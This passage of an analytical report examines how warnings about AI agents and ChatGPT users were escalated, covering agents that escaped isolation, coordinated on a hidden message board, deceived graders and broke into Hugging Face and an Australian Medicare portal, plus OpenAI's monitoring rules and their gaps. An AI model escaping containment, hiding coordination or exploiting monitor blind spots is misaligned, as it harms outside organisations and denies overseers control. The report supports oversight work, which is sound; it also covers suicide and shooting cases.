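Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards running. These caught considerably more of the bad actions than had been caught originally, and OpenAI rated all the misses low in severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out. A stricter judge might have rated it more severe. Replays are also imperfect evidence because a model does not always repeat its behaviour,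 so a session with no alarms may mean only that the model did nothing wrong this time.

This is still a good example of how to respond to an alert. People were watching, somebody with the authority to pause the model did so, and OpenAI retested the model on its old failures before giving it back to staff. However, OpenAI is the only source, its account gives no dates for the pause, and withdrawing an internal research tool loses no customers. The new monitor also lets users resume a session if they judge the alert to be false, and the user is often the person who most wants the work finished.

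The pause also could not keep the method from spreading. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and a series of later record attempts cited it. That did no obvious harm, but a leaked password or instructions for a weapon would have spread the same way.

### The signals before the break-in

The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began in training runs for research models that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents that should have been isolated from each other and from the internet got around both restrictions and started leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. The table lists the signals as they appear in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The last column adds a judgement, which is not OpenAI's, about what a working escalation rule would have required.

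| Date in 2026 | Signal, and who saw it | What OpenAI did | What a working rule would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the later response in July remained unaware of the message board | A report to a named person who could stop the runs, and a search for other runs doing the same |
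| 27 June | Security software raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cyber test that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | A halt until someone with authority over the model had reviewed the case |
| 5 July | After heavy agent activity crashed the shared service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known holes, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July | No restart until staff knew why the agents had done it and had tested whether they could do it again |
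| 8 to 13 July | Agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July, undetected by OpenAI | Nothing | Live monitoring of the tests, with the power to halt them |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data | A check on whether OpenAI's own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Security software flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | A halt within an hour |

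On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and the companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

The rule for 17 July is hard to follow without hindsight. Many companies use Hugging Face, and most would have asked the same question OpenAI did. But less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had discovered that agents had taken over one of its own services during a hacking test. This gave OpenAI a reason, which other customers did not have, to check its own agents.

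The earlier entries require much less hindsight. The late-May sighting came about six and a half weeks before the break-in, and the 27 June alert came two weeks before it. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the technical report shows that the 27 June responders had also identified the board. Escalation therefore failed more than detection did, since at least two groups of employees had seen the board but the people deciding whether to restart the tests lacked that information.

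OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ slightly on how much blame it deserves for not responding earlier. The company conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in the shorter post that they "should have".

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, the passwords and keys that OpenAI's systems use, and took control of more of its machines. OpenAI caught the agents only because they had turned back to its own network. Otherwise, the company might have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

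### Why the tests kept running

OpenAI has not explained the advice of 27 June, but the setting suggests a reason. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. An engineer who traced an alert about hacking to a hacking test could take it as a sign that the test was working, even though the alert was accurate.

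Responders on 5 July took the problem seriously, but mainly as a security issue. They repaired the compromised service and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. This also erased the message board as a side effect. The agents had not changed, and they were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Fixing a flaw is much less useful against a model than against a human intruder who may never return, because the model will face the same difficult tasks again and look for another flaw.

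The distinction between security and behaviour also caused confusion later. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a traditional security incident because it had affected the security of OpenAI and others, but treated a separate episode involving a German wiki as misalignment. A company can have good reasons to classify incidents this way, but a team that sees only its own category may miss a warning relevant to both. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories and may require several specialist teams to work together.

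OpenAI's monitors that read models' written reasoning could have given a stronger warning, but they did not run on these tests. Before July, the company had used them mainly on internal coding work and many of its frontier training runs, which it considered riskier. The evaluation combined a capable model, reduced safeguards and a task that rewarded breaking into systems. Such risks are easy to miss in an evaluation because no customer is using the model.

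The tests also gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere for answers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and tasks from that unsolved group made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. OpenAI later reviewed a training run for the model that led the attack and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as training continued. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this trend "was not that hidden". That seems fair, but the trend couldn't serve as a warning until someone measured it, and OpenAI measured it after the break-in.

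Commercial pressure does not convincingly explain these failures. The model that drove the attack was a research prototype with no launch date. OpenAI had lost about two days of cyber tests when it restarted them on 7 July, and stopping one test on 27 June would probably have caused little disruption. As with the GPT-4o update in 2025, people took a risk to avoid a small setback because they did not think the danger was large. The quick restart suggests that staff were keen to keep testing, but OpenAI does not tie it to a deadline in either of its accounts.

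The case of the long-running model therefore differs mostly in the attention OpenAI paid to it. Both models kept working when earlier ones would have given up, but OpenAI had noticed this tendency in the long-running model and built a monitor for it. By 20 July that model had been back in use for several weeks, so the monitor was probably already running when other agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI had the right idea internally but had not yet applied it to its cyber tests.

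### "More than a day" of warning

OpenAI says that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own counterfactual and warrants some caution. OpenAI improved its review methods after the incident using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, and a detector naturally does well on the case its designers have studied. Catching the behaviour in July without that knowledge, or catching something new, would be a harder test.

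Security software had already alerted staff on 27 June, and they let the test continue. An alert a day before the break-in would have helped only if the person who received it had responded differently.

The claim is still plausible. Agents had reached the internet by 8 July, three days before they first extracted information from Hugging Face's systems, so a monitor had plenty of time to notice them. They also made little attempt to hide what they were doing from a human reader. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", and a system that reads such text as it appears has a good chance of catching the problem. But OpenAI already had two weeks' warning from the June alert and more than six from the May sighting. It had not acted on those warnings, and better monitoring would have added another, so the new rules for responding matter at least as much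 as the new software.

### The August rules

OpenAI published its new monitoring rules on 18 August, in the same post that described that month's training pauses. They work as follows:

1. They cover reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model can use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they also cover all other use with tools inside the company, a requirement OpenAI added once it thought the model might be Critical.
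2. A first automated check runs constantly. It consists of classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces one at a time.
3. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power. They examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for signs of unauthorised access, theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
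4. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing the activity.
5. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
6. Those teams have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

With the last step, an engineer following the August rule needs a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June an engineer seems to have needed a reason to stop it. This should help a tired person on call, who can now stop expensive work by following the rule, without having to prove that a disaster is coming.

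The first half-hour begins only when the system flags the activity, so more than an hour can pass between an agent's action and a pause. The strict deadline also applies only to the most severe alerts. Three teams share the duty to act, which helps if one is asleep but may leave each waiting for another. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it would define more clearly who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

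The definition of a false alert matters just as much. In June, the responders could have called their alert false because the activity belonged to an authorised test, or true because the agents were doing things the test did not authorise. If they had called it false, the August rule would have let the test continue. OpenAI planned to settle this with a list of behaviours that always require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a list would have covered the message board, whatever test the agents were taking.

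Unlike a pause, which is temporary, the monitoring continuously requires extra computing power, roughly 20% on average. Managers who want to run more experiments can always free some computers by narrowing what the monitors cover.

### Why people ignore alarms

A second automated check can determine whether people take alerts seriously. In a hypothetical example, a company runs one million sessions a day, 10 of which are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones. Even with this accuracy, the company will receive about 1,000 false alerts a day and only 9 true ones.

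Now the company adds a second check, which removes 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones. About 8 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. The table assumes a person needs 15 minutes to examine an alert and each pause costs $10,000 in idle computers and lost time.

| Each day | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | About 8 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | About 10 |
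| Chance that an alert is true | Less than 1% | About 45% |
| Staff time to examine every alert | About 252 hours | About 4.5 hours |
| Cost of pausing for every alert | About $10 million | About $180,000 |
| Dangerous sessions that reach nobody | 1 | About 2 |

With one check, an alert arrives every 86 seconds. An engineer who dismisses every alert without looking will be right more than 99% of the time. One who follows the rule and pauses each flagged session will stop about 110 safe sessions for every dangerous one, and will have to explain this to colleagues whose work is late. If a launch is a week away, those colleagues will probably ask for a higher threshold or an exemption, and their request will sound reasonable. The company may never formally abandon the rule, but people will learn that nothing bad happens when they ignore it.

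With two checks, the engineer receives an alert about every 80 minutes, and nearly half of the alerts are correct, so dismissing one without reading it is now clearly reckless. The company can afford to pause for every alert, since pausing now costs about $22,000 per dangerous session caught, down from $1.1 million. Managers under deadline pressure may still complain about the pauses, but they can no longer object that the alarms are almost always wrong.

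The drawback is that the second check discards roughly one more dangerous session a day. A company should accept that if the alternative is a system that its staff ignore, but perhaps not if one missed session could cause a catastrophe. The company could send the most serious alerts straight to a person, even if many were false.

Using two stages also saves computing power. In the example, the investigator reads about 1,000 sessions instead of a million. Even if it used 50 times as much computing power as each session it examined, it would add only about 5% to the total.

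The example treats every session separately, but about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. When many agents are involved in the same activity, a monitor has to catch only one of them to expose the rest. But their sessions are not independent chances to catch the behaviour, because a monitor that does not recognise it may miss all 1,200. OpenAI's post of 18 August gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether its system is closer to the left column or the right.

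### The first test, on 20 September

The first publicly known test of the August rules came about a month later. During a training run, a research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. It was not supposed to have live internet access, but it found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the model checked the connection by asking the chatbot for the capital of France. The model then sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from its task.

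OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, half the time the company had allowed for an alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, which left staff confused about whether to stop the run. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

That was about two hours longer than the August rule allows for a severe alert. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough to run, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Breaking that assumption very likely counts as crossing a critical security boundary. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the rule as requiring an immediate halt whenever staff could not clear an alert in time. OpenAI wrote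 only that it "expected" them to pause the activity, and in September they took much longer.

The automatic system may have slowed the human response. A reviewer who believes that software will stop a dangerous run may assume that a run that continues has passed the software's checks. One remedy is to make the reviewer responsible for confirming that the run has stopped, even when the system should have stopped it. Another is a drill in which staff trigger an alert on a harmless run and time the shutdown. OpenAI said in August that it was adding automated probes to check whether its controls worked as intended, but there is no public information on whether these had tested the shutdown before 20 September.

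On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute found that an OpenAI model it was testing had taken unauthorised actions involving outside accounts and services. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. The comparison is rough because the two cases involved different systems, but it suggests that a faster stop is possible and that OpenAI's one-hour target was realistic.

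### The pause and the restart

OpenAI responded much more forcefully after stopping the run. It decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It also abandoned training the model that had reached the internet, although the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that the security upgrades OpenAI made after July had proved insufficient.

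OpenAI responded much more cautiously in September than it had in July. In July, it restarted its cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. In September, it stopped work on its best models for more than a week because an agent had sent questions to a chatbot. By then OpenAI had accidentally attacked another company and was under close public scrutiny, so the rules alone probably do not explain the change. Still, OpenAI interrupted valuable work over an incident that had apparently done little harm.

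OpenAI would resume training only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat its own defences). It resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which must be counted from the day of the incident. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause later, so some of its other work may have stopped for fewer than 11 days.

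During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. Some of these weaknesses let agents leave their isolated environments and reach the live internet. Before it resumed training, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also moved towards completely offline training environments, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents as part of a new approach to containment.

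These were substantial grounds for restarting. The red-teaming found serious problems, which suggests it was a real attempt to break the defences. But one of the two conditions required only more testing, not a particular result. OpenAI could have met that condition however many escapes the testers found, as long as it then judged the repairs good enough. A firmer condition might have required a fixed number of further attacks without an undetected escape, and a successful shutdown drill within 30 minutes. The decision would then have depended less on the judgement of people who were waiting to resume their work.

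OpenAI also worded its summary of the results carefully. According to The Tribune, the company claimed only that its testers had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. There might still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. Some such risk is unavoidable, since nobody can prove that a complex computer system has no more holes, but it made the decision to resume depend heavily on the monitors.

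### How far the monitors can see

The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified the repairs. OpenAI also reported, when it released Astra, that written reasoning had become less reliable to monitor.

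The July records may make monitoring look more reliable than it is, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were unusually easy to read. OpenAI found that they openly discussed their attempts to deceive the automatic graders and made little effort to fool human reviewers. A monitor that performs very well on those records can catch a model that announces its plans, but it may do much worse with one that writes less down or gives a misleading account of what it is doing.

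Chain-of-thought monitoring is only one part of the August system. The first check examines the model's internal activity rather than its words, and the investigators also look at how it uses its tools. Both methods can work when the written reasoning is unhelpful. However, classifiers have to learn which patterns of internal activity indicate trouble, and they too may miss a new kind of trouble. Actions are harder to disguise, but an investigator that relies on them can raise the alarm only after the agent has started to act. By then the agent may be a few minutes from doing damage, while a person who receives the alert has half an hour to decide.

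## When monitoring flags a user in danger or a dangerous user

An engineer who gets an alert about a training run can usually end the danger by stopping the run. An alert about a ChatGPT user is harder to act on because OpenAI controls only the user's account. Two sets of lawsuits concern what the company did after its software flagged someone. The first involves a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. The second followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account.

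### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with their son and encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for a user's family, alleges that OpenAI's software checked every message the user sent and flagged 377 for self-harm. Its confidence was above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age. The family says that OpenAI could stop conversations and send messages to human reviewers, and that it routinely blocked requests for copyrighted text, but that it never stopped a conversation with him.

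If these figures are right, the software flagged many worrying messages but did not necessarily identify a crisis. The family alleges that OpenAI could have looked for patterns across whole conversations and that this would have revealed the danger, which is different from alleging that the company did so and ignored the result. The software also gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last image he uploaded, hours before he died. A rule based on the running total of flags could have made up for that error. If ten flags in a week had sent the case to a person, someone would have been looking at it before the final night.

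The family blames OpenAI's wish to keep people using ChatGPT. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a flat refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to help users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". That instruction would have suited a company seeking longer conversations, but it doesn't establish that motive. A well-meaning designer might have chosen it too, since a refusal can feel like rejection to someone who has just confided in a chatbot. Still, a chatbot that stays in the conversation needs some way to bring in a person, because otherwise people might never learn of the danger.

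The model's own safeguards were also weakest in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the lawsuit was filed that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on one self-harm measure when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5% when the company later tested it in multi-turn conversations. The family says the testing was inadequate partly because OpenAI rushed the launch.

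OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Claims Journal (2025) reported that, in a November court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used it. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI also argued he had misused the product, because its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The company accused the family of quoting selectively from chat logs that remain sealed. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

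The argument about causation is serious, and a court would need the full logs to judge it. The argument about the terms is much weaker as a defence of the safeguards, because a suicidal teenager is likely to break such a rule. The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that the chatbot did not simply ignore the danger. But they also suggest that OpenAI needed another response, since a user who keeps returning to the subject after dozens of referrals is probably not getting enough help.

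The case has moved slowly. A San Francisco judge coordinated it with similar lawsuits at the end of January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12 and said they would be on hold until a trial judge was assigned. As far as public reports show, no court had ruled on the merits by early December.

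The family wants damages, and the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they also asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of self-harm. Thubron writes that OpenAI has since stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it relaxed some other mental health restrictions a month later. OpenAI has also developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

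A later lawsuit raises the question of whether those changes were enough. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life in March 2026 and died 23 days later, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They say the chatbot had information about his age and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. If they are right, OpenAI still had no reliable way to alert a parent when a child showed signs of danger.

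### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and human reviewers examined the account. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

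On 10 February 2026, the user killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It also discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. She had continued to discuss violence there for months, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

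Before the Hugging Face break-in, warnings about OpenAI's agents had failed to reach the people making the decisions. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the warning reached them but did not meet the standard they applied. The ban then made OpenAI less likely to see evidence of an imminent attack, because it closed the account where that evidence would have appeared. A company that waits for signs that an attack is imminent has to keep monitoring the user, and if it bans the user instead, it should probably treat the ban as its last good chance to consider a referral.

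A report to the police might not have prevented the shooting, since officers had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. But OpenAI knew only what the user had typed, while police could have considered the conversations alongside those visits. A threat that looked vague to OpenAI might have looked more credible to the police, which is a reason to report doubtful cases.

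### What OpenAI changed and what Canada asked for

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa to explain how it decides which cases to send to the police. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, sent him a letter describing a new referral standard. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new standard, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June to the police.

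She also made several commitments:

- OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had requested.
- It would improve its detection of banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous.
- It would periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.
- It would work with the Canadian government on its referral criteria and on transparency about its reports to police.

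O'Leary's letter also points to a missed opportunity to re-examine old cases. She wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so some of this work started before the shooting. She did not say when the final version took effect, or whether anyone had applied it to earlier cases. A company that lowers its threshold can check its recent bans against the new one. This takes some staff time, but the software has already found the accounts and reviewers have already read them.

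Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed another 30 around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The province has also sued. When it hired lawyers in July, it said it sought help with the cost of rebuilding, including a new school (Western Standard, *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*).

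### Why companies hesitate

After a classifier flags a conversation in a consumer product, a reviewer may read it. The company can then cut off the conversation or ban the user, and in the most serious cases it can contact the family or the police. The table shows how far each case went and the main reasons a company might stop at each step.

| Step | Raine, as the family alleges | Tumbler Ridge | Reasons not to act |
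|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Flagged 377 messages but missed the last image | Flagged the first account | More flags interrupt more harmless conversations and create more work |
| Human reviewer | Nobody intervened | Staff reviewed and debated the case | Reviewers cost money and read private conversations |
| Cut-off or ban | OpenAI ended no conversation | OpenAI banned the account, but the user opened another | The company loses usage, and a person in crisis may feel abandoned |
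| Family | No contact | No public record of contact | The user may be an adult, or unsafe at home |
| Police | No contact | No contact until after the attack | A mistaken report can frighten or endanger an innocent person |

The incentive to keep users engaged matters most in the early steps. ChatGPT's heaviest users are valuable to OpenAI, and a person in crisis may use it for hours a day, as Raine allegedly did. Automatically ending these conversations would reduce that use, but it might also harm the person. A better rule would stop the chatbot from discussing suicide methods while letting it keep talking to the person and offer to bring in someone who can help.

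When a company decides whether to report a user to the police, losing that customer hardly matters. OpenAI was already banning the Tumbler Ridge user, so reporting her would have cost it almost nothing. The commercial risk is a reputation for reporting people. Users tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and they may stop or switch to a rival if they think an employee could send their words to the police. O'Leary cited the privacy of "the vast majority" of users who behave responsibly.

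OpenAI has treated suicide and violence differently. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a news aggregator's summary, states that in August 2025 the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. There is a good argument for the distinction, because a person who threatens others endangers people who have no say in the matter, while a police visit can make a suicidal person's situation worse. But that argument is much less persuasive as a reason not to contact a 15-year-old's parents, unless there are signs that the parents are part of the danger.

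In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI tried to keep the attacker's logs sealed, citing the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law that limits when some services may disclose users' messages. A federal judge found that the company had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT and ordered the logs unsealed on 8 December, with some redactions, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The judge was ruling on court records and did not decide when a company should call the police.

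### Should OpenAI report more people?

A lower threshold for reporting users to police would catch some attackers who never describe a complete plan. It would also flag novelists, players of violent games, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts they will never act on. Armed officers would visit some of them. OpenAI operates in many countries, and in some of them a police report could endanger someone who had only written about violence. People who need to talk may also keep quiet, and a careful attacker can move to a service that doesn't report anyone.

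How serious these objections are depends on numbers that OpenAI has not given. O'Leary's letter included no count of flagged accounts, referrals or mistaken reports. To see which numbers matter, suppose that each week software flags one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million users (the April 2025 figure) for possible violence, a reviewer spends an hour on each case, and reviewers refer one case in 100 to the police.

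| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Flagged users | 50,000 a week |
| Reviewers needed, at 40 hours a week | 1,250 |
| Cost of review, at $50 an hour | $130 million a year |
| Police referrals | 26,000 a year |
| Police work, at four hours a referral | 104,000 hours a year, or about 58 full-time officers |

On these assumptions, a large company could pay the reviewers, and police forces around the world could handle the reports. The effect on the people reported is a harder problem. If one referral in 1,000 involved someone who would otherwise have carried out an attack, police would have a chance to stop 26 attacks a year, but they would also receive reports about nearly 26,000 other people. Many people would think that worthwhile, especially if most of the contacts were quiet conversations. If the figure were one in 100,000, the same system would find an attacker about once every four years,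 and the case for it would be much weaker.

The June 2025 standard was probably too high. OpenAI has since abandoned it, and requiring a visible, imminent plan fits poorly with how people talk to chatbots. How far the threshold should fall is less clear. OpenAI could help answer that by publishing, without identifying anyone, how many users it flags, reviews and refers, and what police later find. O'Leary promised transparency, which could cover these figures, but did not specify what OpenAI would publish or when.

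A company also has options that go further than a ban but stop short of calling the police. It could ask an outside threat-assessment team to review a doubtful case, or keep the case open for several months and watch for the user's return. Either would have been useful in June 2025, when OpenAI's staff were worried but its leaders did not think they had enough evidence for a referral.

### Laws on crisis protocols

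New York and California have laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that can keep up something like a personal relationship with a user. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. As enacted, both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service such as a hotline. SB 243 also requires operators to publish their protocols and lets people injured by a violation sue. When the operator knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires the chatbot to remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human.

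Neither law, as enacted, requires the operator to have a person review the conversation or to contact a parent or the police. Both therefore concentrate on one of the cheapest responses, referring the user to crisis resources, which OpenAI says ChatGPT did more than 100 times for Adam Raine. SB 243 also requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, which might have mattered more in his case.

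It is too early to know how well companies follow these laws. Starting in July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they issue, though the reports will not show how many of the people referred got help. Until then, outsiders can read a company's protocol but have few ways to check whether the chatbot follows it beyond testing the product themselves or obtaining logs through a lawsuit.

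The crisis-referral requirements in both laws also cover only users who may harm themselves, so they would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. In Canada, Castanet's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* reported that Solomon said after the shooting that all options were open but would not say whether the government would regulate chatbots. British Columbia has since pressed the federal government to change the Criminal Code to deal with AI. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reported that in November Niki Sharma, the province's departing attorney general, urged the incoming government to continue that effort and the lawsuit, saying that "big tech has been left to regulate itself" for too long.

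## How outsiders learn that a safeguard failed

The public learned about OpenAI's debate over the Tumbler Ridge account from a newspaper, and about the flagged messages in the Raine case from a lawsuit. In both cases someone had already died. During 2026, models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Several of those organisations didn't notice, so they depended on the AI companies to tell them.

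### From break-in to announcement

The table covers five episodes. The dates for Meta and Google come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which does not say when either company noticed the problem or told the victims. Where a source gives only the month, the last column shows a range.

| Episode | Break-in | Company noticed | Victim told | Public | Break-in to public |
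|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 to 20 July | 20 July, though Hugging Face had already found an intrusion | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 days, 10 days |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the government | 98 days |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
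| Meta: one company | No date | No date | No date | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google: three companies | May | No date | No date | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |

Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face dated the start of the attack to 9 July, which would add two days to both figures in the first row.

Most of the delay in Anthropic's disclosure came before it began looking for break-ins. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old test records on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. It contacted the victims three days later and published its account three days after that. But the earliest records dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for at least 12 weeks. The tests had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic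 and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs as they came in would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The first two organisations it reached had not detected anything.

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare portal in June, and the company's security team had documented the episode by 12 August. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to inform the Australian government, compared with Anthropic's three. OpenAI was searching through far more material, "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That helps explain why it took up to 55 days to find the episode, but not why it waited another month to report it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted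 to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The notice was a short email to a public inbox for security tips. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later complained of an 84-day wait. The wait was 83 days on either country's calendar, but his count used the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email.

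Australia caused some of the remaining delay. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked the inbox once a day and read the email about 35 hours after it arrived. Prime Minister Albanese's office did not hear for nine days. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement", and staff in the responsible minister's office worried that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready. A victim may also want to keep a breach quiet, at least for a while, so telling the victim does not guarantee that the public will find out. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that when the government went public, Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

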